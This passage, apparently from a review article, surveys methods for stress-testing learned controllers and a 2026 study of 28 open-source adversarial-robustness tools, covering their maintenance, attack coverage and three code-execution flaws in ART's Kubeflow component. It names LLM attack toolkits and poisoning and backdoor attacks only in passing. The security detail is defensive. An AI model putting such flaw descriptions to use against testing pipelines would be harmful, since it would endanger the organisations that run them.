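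Tests can also cover too narrow a range of conditions, even in an accurate simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a driving controller that looks highly reliable under its training conditions, typically one road surface and one initial state, but performed acceptably in only 16.9% of 1,152 simulated trials designed around the physical causes of failure. For agents that almost never fail, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) proposes trying the hardest tasks first, then spreading tests evenly if those reveal no failures. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a tool for testing policies and also covers metamorphic testing, where the tester makes a controlled change to the environment and checks that the agent adapts as expected. None of these methods requires a probability for each disturbance, so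 a wrong wind model does less harm, but their results aren't failure rates.

Other researchers correct the simulator with a few tests on the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in that is easier to test to predict where the target system will fail, then tests the target there and adjusts the predictions by the observed errors. In driving, manipulation and walking-robot tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) takes a similar approach and notes that a poor initial model can slow the correction, especially for complex systems.

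## Twenty-eight tools examined: maintenance, coverage and security flaws

Developers may stop updating the software that robustness tests depend on, as happened with the original Armory. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) investigated how common this is. They collected the public GitHub records of 28 tools and checked when each tool was last changed.

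### How 334 candidates became 28 tools

Owotogbe and colleagues began with 11 well-known toolboxes from an earlier comparison, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. They took 43 search terms, such as "adversarial attacks" and "import art", from these tools' documentation and code, and searched GitHub for matching projects and code. For each term they kept up to ten results from each search. After removing duplicates and the original 11, they had 334 candidates. They inspected these by hand and rejected 317, including tutorials, loose collections of scripts, code that only reproduces one paper, and projects without an open-source licence. The remaining 17 and the original 11 make up the 28.

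This method favours popular tools whose descriptions use the same words as those of the 11. AdvLib, the source of some of the best attack code in AttackBench, isn't among the 28, and neither are HEART, testRNN, DeepConcolic or α,β-CROWN. AdaStress was ineligible because it is written in Julia and the search covered only Python projects. The results therefore represent attack libraries much better than verifiers or coverage tools.

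### Five active tools

A tool counted as active if its main branch had received at least one commit (a recorded change to the code) in the 180 days from 25 July 2025 to the study's reference date, 21 January 2026. Five tools were active and 22 were inactive. The owner of the remaining tool, PromptBench, had archived it, which makes the code read-only.

| Active tool | What it tests | Number of attacks |
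|---|---|---|
| ART | Many kinds of model, mostly for images | 74 |
| SecML-Malware | Classifiers that detect Windows malware | 15 |
| LLMart | Large language models | 6 |
| SecML-Torch | Deep-learning models in PyTorch | 5 |
| ASTRA-RL | Probably large language models | 3 |

ASTRA-RL is named for adaptive stress testing, the method behind AdaStress, and the system it tests doesn't have to be a reinforcement-learning policy, despite the "RL" in its name. Owotogbe and colleagues don't describe what it tests, but they count three tools for large language models, and PromptBench and LLMart are clearly two of them. ASTRA-RL is the most likely third, because none of the other 25 tools fits that category as well.

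Testers can choose between two maintained attack libraries for image networks, ART and SecML-Torch. ART has about 15 times as many attacks.

The number of active tools depends heavily on the 180-day rule. Six of the inactive tools, including TextAttack and DeepRobust, had their last commit earlier in 2025, so a 13-month window would have raised the count from five to at least eleven. Twelve others, including CleverHans, Torchattacks and AutoAttack, were more clearly inactive, as their last commits dated from 2023 or earlier.

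Five of the tools were still active when Owotogbe and colleagues estimated how long a tool lasts. Leaving them out would make tools look shorter-lived than they are. The Kaplan-Meier method, common in medical statistics, includes them by counting each project for as long as it has been observed. For example, suppose three projects stopped after 1, 2 and 4 years, and two more were still active at ages 3 and 5. Four of the five outlast year 1, three of the remaining four outlast year 2, and one of the two still under observation outlasts year 4. Multiplying these shares in turn gives survival rates of 80%, 60% and 30% after years 1, 2 and 4, so the median lifetime is 4 years. Counting only the three finished projects would give a median of 2 years.

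For the real tools, excluding PromptBench, the median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, and the estimated chance of still being active after five years was 30%. The same section of the paper also gives a median of 34.7 months and a five-year figure of 25.5%. The medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the shorter one probably covers the time up to the last commit and the longer one also includes the 180 days without commits that followed. Few of the tools are old enough to provide much evidence about survival beyond five years.

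### What inactivity does and doesn't mean

Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive tool may still work. It may be finished, or its developers may be working outside the main branch. AutoAttack is an example, because researchers still use it to compare models and frequent changes would make it less useful for that.

The study also compares the active and inactive groups on 12 measures, such as the number of contributors and closed bug reports. Six still differed after a statistical correction for multiple comparisons. This isn't very informative, because the groups were defined by recent commits and the active one was bound to have more of them. The active group also has just five tools, so ART dominates its averages. The study calls the comparison exploratory.

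Active tools don't always close issues (bug reports or requests) faster than inactive ones. ART's developers took an average of 173 days to close an issue, while Foolbox, which is inactive, averaged 149. ASTRA-RL's average was under an hour, but it had closed only one issue.

### What the tools cover

The 28 tools list 585 attacks in total, although many are the same attack in different libraries. Evasion attacks make up 89.1%, and the rest are poisoning, backdoor and model-extraction attacks. Anyone testing whether an outsider has tampered with training data therefore has far fewer tools to choose from.

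| Kind of system | Tools |
|---|---|
| Deep-learning models | 13 |
| Traditional machine-learning models | 5 |
| Language-processing models | 4 |
| Large language models | 3 |
| Federated learning, in which several parties train one model together | 1 |
| Networks that work on graphs | 1 |
| Models that combine images and text | 1 |

The table has no category for recurrent networks. An LSTM that reads sensor data would fall under deep-learning models, along with every image network. Of the 13 tools in that category, ART can test such an LSTM with the dropout workaround described earlier, but the table doesn't show which of the other 12 can.

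The study has no category for reinforcement-learning policies either. This is weak evidence that tools for testing them are rare, because the search terms came from toolboxes built for other kinds of model. The search could easily have missed a library described in terms of agents, observations and rewards. The study supports the narrower conclusion that someone looking for a policy-testing tool won't find one by starting from the best-known robustness toolboxes.

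### Features and popularity as a guide

The search started with 11 toolboxes from Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI* (2025), which compared them on community support, popularity and versatility, using documentation and GitHub data. The comparison helps testers find tools with the right attacks, but it describes each tool at one point in time.

Of those 11 toolboxes, only ART was active in January 2026. The other four active tools came from the wider search. A tester choosing from the older list would probably pick a tool that nobody was updating, and popularity would be a poor guide to which tools were maintained. These are the figures for some of the image tools.

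| Tool | GitHub stars | Attacks | Last commit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 18 | 2023 | Inactive |
| ART | 5,784 | 74 | 2025 | Active |
| Foolbox | 2,936 | 55 | 2024 | Inactive |
| Torchattacks | 2,135 | 34 | 2023 | Inactive |
| AutoAttack | 733 | 4 | 2023 | Inactive |
| SecML-Torch | 102 | 5 | 2025 | Active |

GitHub users add stars to projects they like and rarely remove them, so old tools keep their totals. CleverHans has the most stars of the 28 tools and gained another 221 in 2025, two years after its last commit.

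Checking whether a tool is maintained doesn't replace the older comparison of features. SecML-Malware, for example, is active but useless for testing a drone's object detector. Maintenance also doesn't show that a tool's attacks are good, since AttackBench rated Foolbox's code above ART's overall. A tester has to check the features first, then the quality of the attacks, then whether the tool still runs.

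### How an unmaintained tool fails

The most visible failure is a crash after a framework changes its interface. If PyTorch's developers rename a function, every tool that calls it under the old name stops working until someone edits the code. ART's developers have made many small repairs of this kind. According to the changelog for version 1.8.1, they had to alter a version check in the object-detection wrapper when PyTorch 1.9 came out. In version 1.19.0, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0*, they replaced a call to a function that another library's developers had marked for removal. Users of an abandoned tool have to make such repairs themselves.

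Dependencies can also conflict. If an attack library requires a version of scikit-learn, a common machine-learning package, below 1.2 and the model under test needs 1.5, the two can't be installed in the same environment. The tester could move the model to the older version, but would then be testing a slightly different system from the one that will run. ART once set an upper limit on the scikit-learn version, and Trusted-AI's *Releases* lists the limit's removal in version 1.17.1 as a way to reduce such conflicts.

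*Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering* (2022) attributes part of the problem to attempts to support every framework in ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. To offer recent attacks, these libraries rely heavily on code from research papers, which may work for only one kind of data, and supporting several frameworks makes the code hard to extend. Emphasising these faults helps the paper's case for its own rival toolbox, but ART has dropped TensorFlow v1 and MXNet, which suggests that supporting many frameworks is indeed difficult.

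Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' issues and proposed code changes for keywords related to this work. "API" appeared in 320 of them and "deprecation" in 104. Half of the closed items that mentioned an API were closed within five days, but a few took so long that the average was 54 days. Items about backward compatibility took a median of 33 days to close, though there were only 15. The most common keyword was "changelog", with 530 matches, nearly all in proposed changes. Many of these are probably automatic proposals to update a dependency, which usually quote the other package's changelog. These figures don't measure how many hours the developers spent.

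Missing attacks are harder to notice because the tool runs without errors. A library that stopped adding attacks before AutoAttack appeared could report 33% robust accuracy instead of 0% for the CVaR-trained network in PRBench.

### Security flaws in ART

A robustness toolkit can also expose the tester's own computers to attack. ART includes a component that runs robustness tests in Kubeflow, software that runs machine-learning jobs as a series of steps on a cluster of machines. A company can use the component to attack every new version of a model automatically. On 12 May 2026, public vulnerability databases listed three flaws in the component, each of which can let an attacker run code on the machine running the test.

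| Flaw | What the attacker has to control | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31228 | The settings for the loss function and the optimiser | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-31229 | The model file, or the setting that selects it | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-31230 | The settings for the input's shape and valid range | 8.8 |

Two of the flaws concern settings. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) explains that the component reads some of its settings as text and evaluates them as Python code without checking them. Anyone who can change these settings can therefore make the machine run a program. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* describes the same mistake in the two settings for the input, which every ART user has to supply in some form.

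The other flaw is in how the component loads the model. PyTorch's usual file format can hold arbitrary Python objects as well as weights, and loading such an object can run code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, the component doesn't use the option that restricts loading to weights. PyTorch has applied this restriction by default since version 2.6, so the flaw should matter mainly to pipelines running older versions.

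The model-file flaw scores higher because its rating assumes the attacker needs no account on the system. The ratings for the other two flaws assume the attacker has an ordinary user's account, so mainly insiders and people with stolen passwords could exploit them.

All versions of ART up to and including 1.20.1 are affected, but only for people who run the Kubeflow component. Someone who imports ART into a script and runs PGD doesn't use that component. Most users of HEART and Lantern probably don't either, since those tools call ART's attacks directly. Pepy, which tracks Python downloads, counted 27,716 downloads of ART in a 30-day period in mid-2026, but nobody has published how many were for Kubeflow.

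People often run robustness tests to check models from suppliers they don't fully trust, which conflicts with the usual advice to open only files from people you trust. If a defence ministry's pipeline automatically tests detectors from three suppliers, a malicious file from one could copy the other two models or alter their scores. The ministry would do better to test each supplier's model on an isolated machine that holds nothing else of value. Red Hat, which includes ART in one of its commercial products, recommends limiting who can create or change pipelines.

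No fixed release had appeared by the summer of 2026. In June, the newest version on Pepy was still 1.20.1, from July 2025. In May, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) listed no fix or workaround from the developers and no known attacks using the flaw, though its automatically generated advice was to upgrade to a fixed version. In early July, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) and Red Hat's entry for CVE-2026-31230 both still had the status "new" and no fixed version listed.

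In August, Red Hat reported that CVE-2026-31228 does not affect four parts of its product, because three don't contain the vulnerable code and the fourth never runs it. This finding covers only that flaw in those parts and does not mean ART has been fixed.

The lack of a fix also calls the label "active" into question. Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, dates ART's latest code change to 12 December 2025. On 9 June 2026, OpenTrain, which checks whether research code still runs, found that the last update was 180 days old. Unless someone changed the code within days, ART became inactive in June by the study's own rule, before the study came out in August.

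Keras, a widely used framework, has a flaw similar to ART's. Loading an untrusted layer configuration can also run code, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12484*.

### Recording the tool with the result

Owotogbe and colleagues propose that organisations treat a robustness tool as part of the evidence and record exactly which version produced each result. They want this information in the AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, data and software that make up an AI system. The tool's name alone isn't enough, because "ART" could mean version 1.15.1, which armory-library requires, or 1.20.1, which has different attacks and supports different frameworks.

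A record that follows their proposal would look something like this for a test of an image network. The values are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | ART 1.20.1, with the address of its repository |
| Date of the test | 3 March 2026 |
| Framework and dependencies | PyTorch 2.6, with a file listing the exact version of every package |
| Configuration | PGD, maximum norm, budget 8/255, step 2/255, 40 iterations, five random starts |
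| Known limitations | No black-box attack; 1,000 images |
| Maintenance state | Active on 21 January 2026: at least one commit in the previous 180 days |

They also recommend keeping the container or other test environment so that someone can repeat the test after the original project disappears. The maintenance entry needs both a date and a rule for what counts as "active", because otherwise the word could refer to any period in any year. ART's entry would probably have changed between January and June.

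Keeping an old environment preserves its security flaws along with its results, so an organisation that reruns a 2026 test in 2029 should do so on an isolated machine, then repeat the test with a current tool. If the old environment reproduces the original figure but the current tool gives a lower one, the newer attacks are probably stronger and the model hasn't changed. Without the old environment, the tester couldn't distinguish stronger attacks from a change in the model or the framework.

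A complete record doesn't make a weak test stronger. If someone runs ART's APGD with five random starts and too little computing time, the result will be inflated even if every setting is recorded. But the record lets a reader who knows the AttackBench findings spot the setting and ask for another run.
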